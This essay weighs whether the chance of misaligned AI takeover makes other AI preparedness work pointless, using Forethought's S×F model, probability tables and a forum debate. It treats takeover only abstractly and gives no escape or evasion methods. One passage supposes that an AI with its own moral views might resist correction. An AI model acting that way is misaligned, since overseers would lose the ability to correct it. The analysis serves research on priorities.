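# How the Probability and Tractability of AI Takeover Bear on Other AI Preparedness Work

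## The objection that takeover makes other AI problems moot

Many researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) think companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Their best-known worry is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with human interests, seize control of the future from humans. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Some of these researchers also work on problems that could arise without a takeover. For instance, a small group of people could use obedient AI to seize a country, or governments could write bad laws for AI systems that turn out to have experiences of their own. Preparedness work means effort on these other problems.

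According to the mootness objection, preparedness work matters little because takeover would make the other challenges irrelevant. How strong this objection is depends heavily on how likely takeover is and how far additional effort can change that likelihood.

### The argument and its two halves

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse state and answer a version of the objection in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The paper sets out the agenda of Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill, a moral philosopher, works. They expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They list many "grand challenges" that would follow, including AI takeover, and define these as developments whose handling makes a significant difference to how well the future goes.

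The preparedness work they propose is fairly concrete. Developers already write specifications of how their models should behave, and someone could decide in advance what a model should do when a president gives an order that may conflict with the US Constitution. They also suggest an international rule requiring broad consent for missions beyond the Solar System, and they want it in place before anyone can launch one. For digital minds (AI systems that may have morally important experiences), they mostly want research into which legal rights would make sense, since almost nobody has tried to work this out.

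In Section 5 of the paper, the sceptic argues that many of these challenges will arise only after someone builds superintelligence. If that superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it takes over and the other challenges no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. The sceptic concludes that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for now. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar "all or nothing" outlook as common among people who expect superintelligence, and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes for it.

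This argument rests on two different claims. The first is that if AI is aligned, future AI labour will be so good and plentiful that early human work adds nothing. The second is that if misaligned AI takes over, early work will have no human decisions to influence. Someone could reject the first claim and still accept the second. For example, even if a space treaty signed this year would bind nations for centuries and no later AI could negotiate a better one, a 95% chance of takeover would leave it only a 5% chance of governing anything humans do in space.

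### What the replies about timing answer

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede a good deal to the sceptic. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, they see limited upside in spending more today on searching for drug candidates by hand. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. Elsewhere they think deferral fails, for several reasons:

- Some challenges arrive before AI can help with them. AI able to disrupt public reasoning may come before AI able to govern that disruption.
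- Some opportunities close early. They expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. Political terms also last years, so today's choices partly fix who holds office when superintelligence arrives.
- Certain bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share.
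- Early work can change who gets superintelligent help, how soon, and of what character. Civil servants in sensitive posts, for example, cannot easily use the best models the public can use.

These are good replies to the half of the objection about aligned AI, but they do little against the other half. The bargain between the US and China, for example, has value only if one of the two countries ends up in control of a superintelligence. If the superintelligence controls both countries, neither gets its 20%. Likewise, the space treaty and better advice for officials help only if humans still make the decisions.

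The point about early challenges also applies to the misaligned half to some extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think humans would probably try to seize power with AI before an AI takeover, because AI systems need less capability to succeed when willing humans with some initial power are helping them. A later takeover couldn't prevent that coup, but it could cut its effects short, and most of the case for worrying about AI-enabled coups is that the resulting regime might last a very long time. Preventing coups therefore keeps some of its value in the misaligned half, but probably not most of it.

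A second partial answer is that some preparedness work may change the chance of takeover, and that work is relevant even if takeover would make other problems moot. MacAskill and Moorhouse give examples when they discuss how the challenges interact. Legal rights for AI systems might reduce their incentive to seize power, by letting them pursue their goals openly, but might also make takeover easier, by giving them more power to start with. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project might ease the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety but raise the risk that a few people end up with too much control. The answer applies only to work that affects the chance of takeover, and for AI rights even the direction of the effect is unclear.

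The paper makes no sustained argument about how likely takeover is. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the risk substantial and more neglected than it should be, and leave the details to others who, they say, have covered it well. That division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the half of the sceptic's argument about misaligned AI mostly unanswered.

### How the answer depends on the probability of takeover

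MacAskill addressed the gap in a March 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Wiblin asked whether he said little about misaligned AI because he doubted the problem was serious. MacAskill said the main reason was that others already covered it. He added that he was also among the more optimistic of the people who worry about AI, and put the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%.

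That figure is close to the takeover probability, p, which is a person's credence that AI takeover will happen. Any value of p needs a stated condition, because the chance of takeover if everyone stopped working on safety differs from the chance if current efforts continue. MacAskill did not state one, but he presumably assumed that current efforts continue.

He then gave two reasons why a lower p makes the other challenges relatively more important. They are more likely to arise, because takeover is less likely to happen first, and takeover itself becomes a smaller problem, "only 10% rather than 70%" in his example. With those numbers, the chance of avoiding takeover triples, from 30% to 90%, while the takeover problem shrinks by a factor of seven. A full calculation would multiply the chance of avoiding takeover by the value of the future that follows. For small changes in p, the takeover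 problem changes by the larger factor when p is below 50%, and the chance of avoiding takeover changes by the larger factor when p is above 50%. Going from 70% to 80%, for example, makes the takeover problem about 1.14 times as large but cuts the chance of avoiding takeover by a factor of 1.5.

MacAskill also said he had talked to people who put existential catastrophe from AI takeover at 70% and were "very on board" with the preparedness agenda. This is weak evidence, because he did not say who they were or how many, and people who talk to him about his research are presumably more sympathetic to it than most. They could also support the agenda and still want nine-tenths of all money to go to takeover prevention. But his account makes it hard to claim that anyone who thinks takeover is likely must regard preparedness work as pointless. MacAskill called the division of resources between takeover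 prevention and preparedness "the big question" and did not propose a split.

### Colbourn's criticism and Moorhouse's reply

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a sharper version of the objection in a reply to the paper's Effective Altruism Forum post (finm, MacAskill and Forethought, 2025), a week after it appeared. He said the paper had left out the most important consideration. In his view, it assumed that humans can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible even in principle. He quoted the paper's own remark that there are reasonable arguments for expecting takeover as the "default" outcome, and concluded that takeover "trumps all the others". He argued that the practical answer is a well-enforced global moratorium on superintelligence. When asked for a number, he put the probability of takeover given superintelligence at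 about 90%, and attributed most of the remaining 10% to exotic factors outside human control.

Moorhouse replied that anyone who thinks takeover is overwhelmingly likely should indeed focus strongly on preventing it. He said that he and MacAskill were not claiming with full confidence that superintelligence can be aligned, but that he thought humanity would more likely than not avoid a full takeover. He took the "default" outcome to mean what happens if nobody takes specific countermeasures, which can be much worse than what will probably happen. He added that the word also implies a real chance of the outcome, perhaps 5% or more. He wrote that it would be misleading to call death the default outcome of a road trip just because everyone would die if the driver did not steer out of oncoming traffic.

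Moorhouse mainly argued that a problem isn't the only one worth working on just because failure on it would undermine work on all the others. Its likelihood and tractability matter too. He gave the example of a wedding, where a traffic accident on the way to the ceremony would ruin all the preparations, but no couple spends the whole budget on car safety. Colbourn objected that traffic accidents are unlikely, and suggested a better comparison would be a wedding where one partner is about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list consider a death trap. In that case, he argued, the couple should spend everything on stopping the launch. Moorhouse answered that he had only meant to illustrate an abstract point, and Colbourn replied that the abstract point adds nothing when the risk is this large.

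Moorhouse seems right about the logic, and the Mars example supports him more than Colbourn allows. Whether the couple should spend the whole budget on stopping the launch depends on whether their money could stop it. If the space agency will ignore them whatever they do, even a 50% risk of death is a poor reason to cancel the caterers. Priorities should depend on marginal tractability, which is how much the next unit of money or labour improves the outcome it targets. A high p makes preventing takeover more valuable, but it doesn't determine how much another million dollars would reduce the risk.

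Moorhouse also tried to show with numbers that the disagreement is milder than it looks. In the example, person A puts p at 60% and person B puts it at 1%. If takeover work and other work are equally tractable at the margin and equally neglected, A should consider takeover work 60 times as important as B does, and other work about 0.4 times as important (40% divided by 99%). The second figure is reassuring because other preparedness work keeps about two-fifths of its value despite the large difference in p. But combining the two figures makes A's relative preference for takeover work roughly 150 times B's, which is a large disagreement. Colbourn reran the comparison with A at 90%, which raises the combined factor to about 890. Both versions assume that tractability stays the same as p changes, an assumption Colbourn rejects outright.

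His reason is that he sees only one effective way to avoid takeover, which is not to build superintelligence. Non-takeover work would then be redundant, because takeover follows if the moratorium fails and the other challenges do not arise if it holds. Moorhouse replied that this made sense, but he may have conceded too quickly. Colbourn proposes a moratorium that lasts until superintelligence can be built safely or the world collectively accepts the remaining risk, and he wrote that the other issues become relevant at that point. Such a moratorium would therefore postpone those issues and give governments more time for slow preparations such as treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse include slowing the intelligence explosion among their recommendations but, as Colbourn complained, do not mention a pause or a moratorium.

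The 90% figure rests on a demand for extreme reliability. Colbourn wanted safety to "at least 13 9s", a failure rate of at most one in ten trillion, and thought that current techniques do not reach three nines. Another commenter, Sharmake, replied that one or two nines might be enough, because most actions an AI system takes use far too little computing power to lead to a takeover. Sharmake put the number of real opportunities in the millions at most, and probably in the hundreds or thousands, and added that developers who caught one attempt could study it and defend against the next. Colbourn doubted that they would catch any. The evidence on both sides was thin. Colbourn relied on published results such as a 90% reduction in deception, which measure something different from the failure rate per opportunity for takeover, and Sharmake's count of opportunities was a guess.

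### What a reader has to decide

The exchange leaves several questions that anyone judging the mootness objection has to answer:

- How likely is takeover, and under what condition? Colbourn's 90% assumes that someone builds superintelligence. MacAskill's 1% to 10% came with no stated condition, so the distance between the two men is hard to measure.
- How much would the next unit of effort lower that probability, and does the answer change as the probability rises? If alignment is impossible, further alignment research cannot prevent takeover, and only work on stopping development could.
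- How much would preparedness work achieve if no takeover happens? *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, another forum post, makes the case that conventional research agendas will not solve problems such as AI welfare or misuse if transformative AI arrives within a decade. That doubt would apply even to someone who thought takeover impossible.
- Which kinds of preparedness work also change the chance of takeover, and in which direction?
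- Can the people involved switch? MacAskill chose his field partly because messy, big-picture questions suit someone trained in ethics and philosophy, and it is not obvious that he would do as much good in alignment research.

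## How the takeover probability enters the calculation

When MacAskill compared a 70% chance of takeover with a 10% chance, he left out how good the future would be if no takeover happened. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), titled "The Basic Case for Better Futures", adds that quantity. It accompanies an essay series by MacAskill on improving the long-run future, and it reduces the problem to a product of two numbers:

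expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of the future's value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. If takeover is the only such catastrophe, S is 1 − p, where p is the probability of takeover.

### Where the product comes from

The derivation starts with all the value that intelligent life from Earth adds to the universe, and separates the value up to 2100 from the value afterwards. Forethought assumes longtermism, roughly the view that the long-run effects of our actions matter most, and so drops the first part. The second part covers two cases:

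expected value = (chance we survive this century × value if we survive) + (chance we do not × value if we do not)

The calculation assigns a value of 0 to the total extinction of life from Earth and 1 to the best feasible future. If failing to survive always leads to a value of 0, the second bracket is zero and only the product remains.

Nearly all the value of a long future lies far off, so a civilisation that gets through this century and collapses in the next adds very little. Strictly, the formula therefore needs another factor for the chance of lasting, say, a billion years. Forethought assumes that nothing we do today changes that chance. The factor would then multiply the value of every option equally, so it can be left out without changing their ranking.

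The assumption that a takeover leaves a future worth zero is harder to defend. Forethought thinks that, from many perspectives, a future under misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. If "survival" meant avoiding a value of exactly zero, most takeovers would count as survival, and preventing them would count as work on F. Forethought therefore defines survival more loosely, as avoiding a future of near-zero value. It defines a person's best feasible future as the 99.99th centile of their probability distribution over how well things could go, and counts any outcome within 0.1 percentage points of zero as near-zero. A catastrophe is then anything that all but guarantees a future worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible one. Setting S equal to 1 − p assumes that every takeover falls below that threshold.

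### What a point of each is worth

If S and F both change a little, the expected value changes by:

(S × change in F) + (F × change in S) + (change in S × change in F)

The last term is tiny when both changes are small, so preparedness work that improves the future we get without a takeover adds S × (change in F), and takeover prevention adds F × (change in S). The mootness objection is right that the value of preparedness work approaches zero as p approaches 100%, because S approaches zero. But the value falls only in proportion to S, so a 50% chance of takeover halves the value that the work would have if takeover were impossible.

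Forethought illustrates the formula with S at 80% and F at 10%. Raising F by one percentage point then adds 0.8% of the value of the best feasible future, and raising S by one point adds 0.1%, so a point of F is worth 8 times as much as a point of S. A second comparison is between 1% cuts in each quantity's shortfall, which is its distance from 100%. F's shortfall is 90 points, so a 1% cut raises F by 0.9 points and adds 0.72% of the value of the best feasible future. S's shortfall is 20 points, so a 1% cut raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.02%, which is 36 times less. Forethought prefers the second comparison, which follows a standard way of defining the scale of a problem and seems more natural for anyone who thinks in terms of solving some fraction of a problem.

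*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) presents the same numbers less formally. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible value, a gain of 2% of that value. Completely fixing the quality of surviving futures would gain 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

The expected value starts at 8%, which leaves a gap of 92 percentage points. The gains from completely solving each problem alone add up to 74 points. The other 18 come from the last term in the formula, and we get them only by solving both problems. Success on either problem makes work on the other more valuable, so someone who devotes their career to preventing takeover has a reason to want other people to improve F.

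Forethought reports a range of estimates it considers reasonable. With S at 65% and F at 50%, a proportional cut in F's shortfall is worth 1.9 times as much as the same proportional cut in S's shortfall. With S at 99% and F at 1%, it is worth 9,801 times as much. Forethought's own guess is that the overall difference in scale is a factor of around 100. None of its examples puts S below 65%, so the supplement has no figure for people who think takeover is more likely than not. Those people are the most likely to raise the mootness objection.

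These ratios measure only the size of each problem. Forethought guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on S but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, these guesses would put F far ahead because of its greater scale. The supplement claims only that F is at least comparable in priority to S, presumably because its authors have limited confidence in their tractability guess. MacAskill says tractability is why he is not confident that work on F comes first.

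### The ratios at higher takeover probabilities

The formula also works for higher estimates of takeover risk. The figures in the table below are this report's own calculations, not Forethought's. They assume that takeover is the only risk that would leave the future with near-zero value, so S is 1 − p. Each entry shows how many times as valuable an improvement in F is as the matching reduction in takeover risk. The "one point" columns compare a one-percentage-point rise in F with a one-percentage-point fall in p, and the "1% of shortfall" columns compare a 1% cut in F's shortfall with a 1% cut in p.

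| p | F = 10%, one point | F = 10%, 1% of shortfall | F = 50%, one point | F = 50%, 1% of shortfall | F = 90%, one point | F = 90%, 1% of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 1.8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 3 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

If F is 10%, improving F is a larger problem than preventing takeover when the probability of takeover, p, is 70%, and the two are equal when p is 90%. Preventing takeover becomes ten times larger only when p reaches 99%. This result is surprisingly favorable to preparedness work. It also helps explain why the people MacAskill mentions can put takeover at 70% and still support the agenda, at least if they share his low estimate of F.

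Both ratios equal 1 when the chance of avoiding takeover, 1 − p, equals F. The "one point" ratio is (1 − p) divided by F. The "1% of shortfall" ratio is the odds of avoiding takeover, (1 − p)/p, divided by F/(1 − F). It varies more widely because odds change faster than probabilities near the extremes. Anyone weighing the objection can therefore compare their estimate of p with 1 − F. If p is larger, takeover is the larger problem on both measures.

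In the "one point" comparison, a high p lowers the value of preparedness work but does not raise the value of takeover prevention. A one-point cut in p is worth F × 1 point whether p starts at 10% or 90%. MacAskill's claim that takeover is a bigger problem at 70% than at 10% holds only in the proportional comparison, where cutting the risk by a hundredth of its starting level removes 0.7 points at 70% and 0.1 points at 10%.

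The proportional measure also clarifies the exchange between Moorhouse and Colbourn. With F at 10%, the problem of F is about 6 times as large as the takeover problem for Moorhouse's person A, who puts p at 60%, and about 890 times as large for person B, who puts p at 1%. They therefore agree that the problem of F is larger. At Colbourn's p of 90%, the two problems are the same size, so his case for working only on takeover would have to rest on their relative tractability, or on a higher value of F than MacAskill's.

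These comparisons assume changes of a fixed size, but how much people can change p may depend on how high it is. The model also uses one value of F throughout, although worlds that narrowly avoid a takeover may turn out worse in other ways.

### How much rests on F

If F is 50% and the other assumptions are unchanged, the break-even point falls from a 90% chance of takeover to 50%. At a 70% chance of takeover, prevention is then ahead on both measures. If F is 90%, the break-even point is 10%, the top of the range that MacAskill gave for existential risk from AI.

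Some people think that most surviving futures are already close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse call one version of this view "easy eutopia", where a eutopia is a future worth at least 90% of the best feasible one. On this version, society could reach eutopia by many different routes without aiming carefully. Even if few kinds of future qualify, society might converge on the right moral view and act on it. Or a few people might have the right view and get most of what they want by trading with everyone else.

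MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this optimism, and MacAskill puts F below 10%. One of his reasons is that the futures people usually call utopian may fall far short of what is possible. A person asked to picture utopia might describe a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of the things we now want. Moving from today's world to that one could be a very small improvement compared with moving from there to the best feasible future.

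Whether this is right depends on ethics at least as much as on forecasting. Someone who thinks value keeps growing with the number and quality of happy minds will put F low, because they will consider the best feasible future enormously better than a pleasant society on Earth. F will be much higher for someone who thinks value levels off once everyone in a large civilisation lives well. The two could agree on every fact about AI, both put p at 70%, and still disagree about whether takeover makes preparedness work a poor priority. The argument's dependence on F is uncomfortable because no experiment on AI systems will settle F's value.

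The value of raising the chance of survival also depends on how good the future would be, as the term F × (change in S) shows. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote the 2020 book of the same name, said he would not be that concerned about existential risk if the future were inevitably heading towards something dreary with hardly any value. Ord is hopeful about the future, citing longer lives, wider literacy and the fall in extreme poverty over the past two centuries, and he concludes that this makes survival matter more.

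He also described a strategy in which humanity first makes itself safe and then spends a long period working out what is good. Under this plan, we only need to avoid the worlds that are clearly among the worst, and we don't yet need to know which would be best. If the plan is likely to succeed once we are safe, F is high and most of the effort should go to preventing catastrophe. But someone has to make sure that the period of reflection happens and that no small group ends it early, and much of that is preparedness work.

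Ord also draws the boundary between S and F differently. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including futures in which we get stuck in a dystopia. A permanent dictatorship worth 2% of the best feasible future would plausibly meet that definition. Forethought would count it as survival, because 2% is well above the near-zero threshold, but with a very low F. Preventing an AI-enabled coup is therefore work on S under Ord's definition and work on F under Forethought's. The expected value of preventing it is the same under both, but combining S from one with F from the other gives the wrong answer.

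### Takeover alongside other catastrophes

So far the calculation has included takeover as the only risk to survival. If there are several independent risks, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each, so a large risk lowers the value of removing a smaller one. Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, credits this point to Appendix D of *The Precipice* in a forum post about his research on the subject.

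If a pandemic has a 1% chance of ending civilisation and AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening, eliminating the pandemic risk raises the overall chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points. The gain falls to 0.1 points if takeover has a 90% chance, and to 0.01 at 99%. If takeover is prevented, the pandemic work regains its value. The same reasoning underlies the mootness objection to work on power grabs and digital minds, which also loses value in proportion to the probability of takeover.

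*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out a less obvious consequence of the rule in detail. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both goes from 1.6% to 3.6% in the first case and only to 3.2% in the second. In the paper's model, the next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to "addressability", which is how much a given investment improves that chance.

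The product S × F has the same form, with F in place of a survival chance. If a point of improvement costs the same on each, the next dollar should go to whichever is lower, so the break-even point is again p = 1 − F. The mootness objection is a sound reason to concentrate on takeover when S is lower, but the same reasoning favours preparedness when F is lower.

The effect is small when every risk is small. Elga, who reports that Ord makes the same point, gives some figures. If we have a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10% more than the same improvement in the second. If the chance of surviving the first is 80%, the difference is about 24%. By the same formula, if the chance of takeover were 90%, reducing it by one percentage point would be worth 9.9 times as much as reducing a 1% risk by one point. In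 his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ord put the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, and the interviewer gave Ord's total for all existential risks as one in six. If the risks are independent, the other dangers reduce the value of eliminating the nuclear risk by only about a sixth. The effect is therefore a modest correction for someone with Ord's estimates, and it becomes a serious argument only with estimates like Colbourn's.

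The other risks leave the table of ratios unchanged only if they are independent of takeover. A 5% chance of a fatal pandemic, for example, would multiply the value of both preparedness work and takeover prevention by 0.95, so their ratio would stay the same. The pandemic risk might not be independent if an AI system used a pandemic to seize control.

People seem to be bad at this sort of problem. Elga and colleagues asked 783 participants in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks to minimise the chance of any disaster. The participants correctly gave more money to the risks that responded best to spending, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks we were least likely to survive. This is some evidence against trusting the intuition that a balanced portfolio must be right, and it slightly favours concentrating on takeover.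 But the study's model assumes that every dollar spent on a risk buys the same improvement, so its optimal allocation is more concentrated than it would be with diminishing returns.

Ord did not conclude that the largest risk should get all the funding. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a contest essay by four critics, calls his mathematics of combined risks very solid but objects that his "Principle of Proportionality" is unjustified. Under this principle, if risks are equally tractable, or we have no idea which is more tractable, the world should ideally fund each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. The critics traced the principle to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who stated it as a conjecture without proof. They also thought AI risk might be less tractable than pandemic risk because researchers understand its mechanism less well. If the principle holds, a dominant takeover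 risk would get most, but not all, of the money for existential risks. The principle does not cover work on F.

### Work that still matters after a takeover

The mootness objection assumes that a takeover leaves nothing for earlier work to improve. To test this, let T be the expected value of the future after a takeover, on the same scale as F. With takeover as the only risk, the expected value of the future becomes:

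(1 − p) × F + p × T

For small changes, the gain from any piece of work is then:

(1 − p) × (change in F) + p × (change in T) − (F − T) × (change in p)

If T is zero and stays zero, and the work doesn't change p, only the first term remains and the objection applies in full. Of the other two terms, one covers work that improves the outcome even if AI takes over, and the other covers work that makes takeover more or less likely.

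A higher p makes raising T more valuable, which is the reverse of its usual effect. Forethought gives the example of choosing an alignment target, the goals or values that developers try to give an AI system. It argues that developers would ideally choose a target that leads to a good future even if a superintelligence escapes their control and disempowers humanity. At a 90% chance of takeover, raising T by one point is worth nine times as much as raising F by one point. Forethought considers work on such targets extraordinarily neglected and expects it to stay that way, because very few people are interested in what a misaligned AI does after it kills everyone.

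It is much less clear whether anyone could raise T by even one point. A takeover usually means that the developers failed to give the AI the goals they intended, so the plan works only if they fail to instill the main goals but succeed in instilling the fallback. That could happen if training partly works, for example if an AI comes to care about the welfare of conscious beings but not about obeying humans. If training fails completely, the plan doesn't help. One point is also a large change on this scale, ten times the threshold below which Forethought treats a future as near-zero.

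The starting level of T matters too, because preventing a takeover gains only the difference between F and T. If p is 50%, F is 10% and T is 5%, preventing a takeover gains half as much as it would with T at zero. Raising F by a point is then worth 10 times as much as lowering p by a point, instead of 5 times. With F at 50%, the same T raises that ratio only from 1 to about 1.1. Whether an AI would do much worse than humans therefore matters more to the calculation for someone who is pessimistic about what humans would do with the future.

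T could also be negative. Forethought considers the possibility that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe and put it to good use if life from Earth never spread. A misaligned AI that filled that space with worthless structures would then leave the universe worse off than if nothing had come from Earth, which makes preventing takeover more valuable. To remove this effect from its comparison, Forethought instead measures value relative to a takeover by AI systems that spread, have no experiences and pursue a valueless goal. It does this so that work against takeover isn't counted as work on F merely because a definition changed.

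### Work that changes the chance of takeover

The last term in the formula matters for any preparedness work with side effects on p. Legal rights for AI systems, for example, could raise or lower p. If T is close to zero, the "one point" columns of the table show how much such a reform could raise p before it did more harm than good. With p at 50% and F at 10%, rights that raised F by one point would be worth having unless they raised p by more than five points. With F still at 10%, the limit is one point when p is 90% and a tenth of a point when p is 99%. With p and F both at 50%, it is one point.

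A person with a high p should therefore judge most preparedness work mainly by its effect on p. If p is 99% and F is 10%, changing p by one point matters more than changing F by nine points. So people like Colbourn have a reason to care about AI rights or the number of AI projects even if they have no interest in the quality of surviving futures. They also have a reason to oppose some preparedness work, whereas the objection alone would only lead them to ignore it.

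Some work would change p, F and T at once. MacAskill's list of promising ways to improve F includes ensuring that advanced AI is "not merely corrigible but also loaded with good, reflective values". A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it. Good values might improve both F and T, but an AI with its own moral views could have a reason to resist correction when it thinks its developers are making a mistake, and that could raise p. Suppose p is 50%, F is 10% and T is zero, and the work raises T by one percentage point and p by two. The gain is 0.5% of the best feasible future and the loss is 0.2%, so the work does more good than harm. If p were 10%, the gain would be only 0.1%, which is less than the loss.

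These limits on p are probably too generous, because the model leaves out all value before 2100. A reform that added five percentage points to the chance of takeover could kill a great many people now alive, and the formula doesn't count their deaths separately. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. Anyone who gives those obligations much weight should accept a smaller increase in p than the formula allows, and should put the break-even point for takeover prevention somewhat below 1 − F.

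## How tractability changes with the probability

The comparisons so far took the size of each reduction in the takeover probability, p, as given. How far effort can lower p depends partly on why p is high. One person might put p at 70% because the outcome depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make, in which case a little effort could matter a great deal. Another might put p at 70% because they are 70% sure that nobody can align a superintelligence, in which case the same effort would probably achieve very little.

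Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) models this difference. Fin Moorhouse wrote the text, Owen Cotton-Barratt had the original idea and Carlo Leonardo Attubato supplied the formal model. The essay opens with someone campaigning for a bill in a city council. In one scenario, the council members are undecided and will vote based on their own judgment and what constituents tell them. In the other, the campaigner suspects that the mayor has already taken a strong public position and that most members will follow it, but doesn't know which side the mayor is on. The campaigner gives the bill even odds in both scenarios. Lobbying a few members seems much more useful in the first, because in the second the mayor's position has probably already settled the outcome.

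The essay is mainly about flourishing, which it defines as reaching a mostly great future if we survive. Moorhouse also applies the model to survival, and the model works the same way for takeover.

### Effort that shifts the log-odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The model assumes that a unit of effort always moves the log-odds by the same amount, α, whatever the starting probability:

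log-odds of the outcome = baseline + α × effort

Adding to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds, so a given programme of work always multiplies the odds by the same factor. For example, work that halves the odds of takeover would cut p from 50% to 33%, or from 10% to about 5%. The same work would only cut p from 90% to 82%, or from 99% to 98%.

For a small amount of effort, the change in probability per unit is:

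α × p × (1 − p)

Moorhouse calls this quantity "movability". It is the same for takeover as for avoiding takeover, because swapping p and 1 − p does not change the product. It is largest, at 0.25α, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.21α at 70%, 0.09α at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01α at 99%.

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* presented an informal version of the idea in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it as a dialogue about computer security for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that works on the risk of takeover. One character hopes to raise a careless drone company's chance of building secure software from 0% to 10%. The second character replies that the odds of failure are closer to 1,000,000 to 1, and that tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success rounds to 0.0% in both cases. She thinks a project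 with a 15% chance would be much more worth helping, since someone might get it to 30% or 80%. A fivefold improvement in the odds would raise it from 15% to about 47%.

### When the true chance is unknown

Nobody knows the true chance of takeover, so the model needs another step. To give the idea of a true chance some meaning, Moorhouse imagines many copies of today's civilisation, with starting conditions that differ in ways almost nobody would notice. The true chance is the fraction of copies in which takeover happens. Someone with p at 70% might think that about 70% of the copies would end in takeover, or that either nearly all or nearly none would, with nearly all more likely.

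Let q be the true chance. A person's p is the average of the values they consider possible for q, weighted by how likely they think each value is. The expected gain from a unit of effort is α times the average of q × (1 − q), which equals the average of q minus the average of q². The average of q² is p² plus the variance, which measures how spread out the possible values are. So:

expected gain = α × (p × (1 − p) − variance of q)

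The variance is never negative, so for a given p, more uncertainty about q always lowers the expected gain. The gain is zero for a person who is certain that takeover is either inevitable or impossible but doesn't know which.

Two people who both put p at 70% can differ roughly eightfold in how much they should expect the same effort to achieve (the figures are this report's own). The first knows that the true chance is 70%, so their expected gain is 0.21α. The second thinks there is a 70% chance that the true figure is 98% and a 30% chance that it is about 4.7%. The second person's average is still 70%, but the variance is about 0.183, so their expected gain is only about 0.027α. About half of that gain comes from the possibility that the true chance is about 4.7%.

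Milder uncertainty lowers the expected gain much less. If every value of q from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, the expected gain is a third lower than if q is known to be 50%. Moorhouse thinks this even spread represents real ignorance poorly, because it makes odds longer than 10,000 to 1 about a thousand times less plausible than a chance between 45% and 55%. He starts instead from the Jeffreys prior, a standard way of representing ignorance about a probability, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Under that prior, the expected gain is half what it would be if q were known to be 50%. Moorhouse remarks that the reductions seem small even for distributions under which the outcome looks almost totally predetermined.

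### Forethought's estimates for flourishing and survival

In his best-guess distribution for the true chance of flourishing, Moorhouse puts most of the weight near zero, about 10% on values between 10% and 95%, and a small bump near 100%. He puts so much weight near zero partly because a great future may require many independent things to go right. Self-reinforcing dynamics give some support to the middling values. For example, a society with fairly good methods for correcting its mistakes might use them to improve the methods themselves. With this distribution, allowing for uncertainty reduces the expected gain from work on flourishing by about 60%.

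Uncertainty also reduces the expected gain from work on survival. Takeover might turn out to be easy to avert, like the millennium bug, or building superintelligence might doom us whatever we do. Moorhouse guesses that the reduction is smaller for survival than for flourishing because we have more evidence about survival. Nuclear near-misses make it hard to believe that survival was ever guaranteed. We can also fairly easily imagine surviving, for example if technological progress mostly stalls at current levels. Allowing for both reductions, work on survival looks about twice as good relative to work on flourishing as it did before.

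This favours takeover prevention, but the case for a smaller penalty is weaker for takeover than for survival in general. Nuclear near-misses provide some evidence about how people handle nuclear weapons, but very little about how hard it is to align a superintelligence. Someone who thinks alignment is either fairly easy or close to impossible should apply a larger penalty to takeover work than Moorhouse applies to survival, possibly even larger than the penalty for flourishing.

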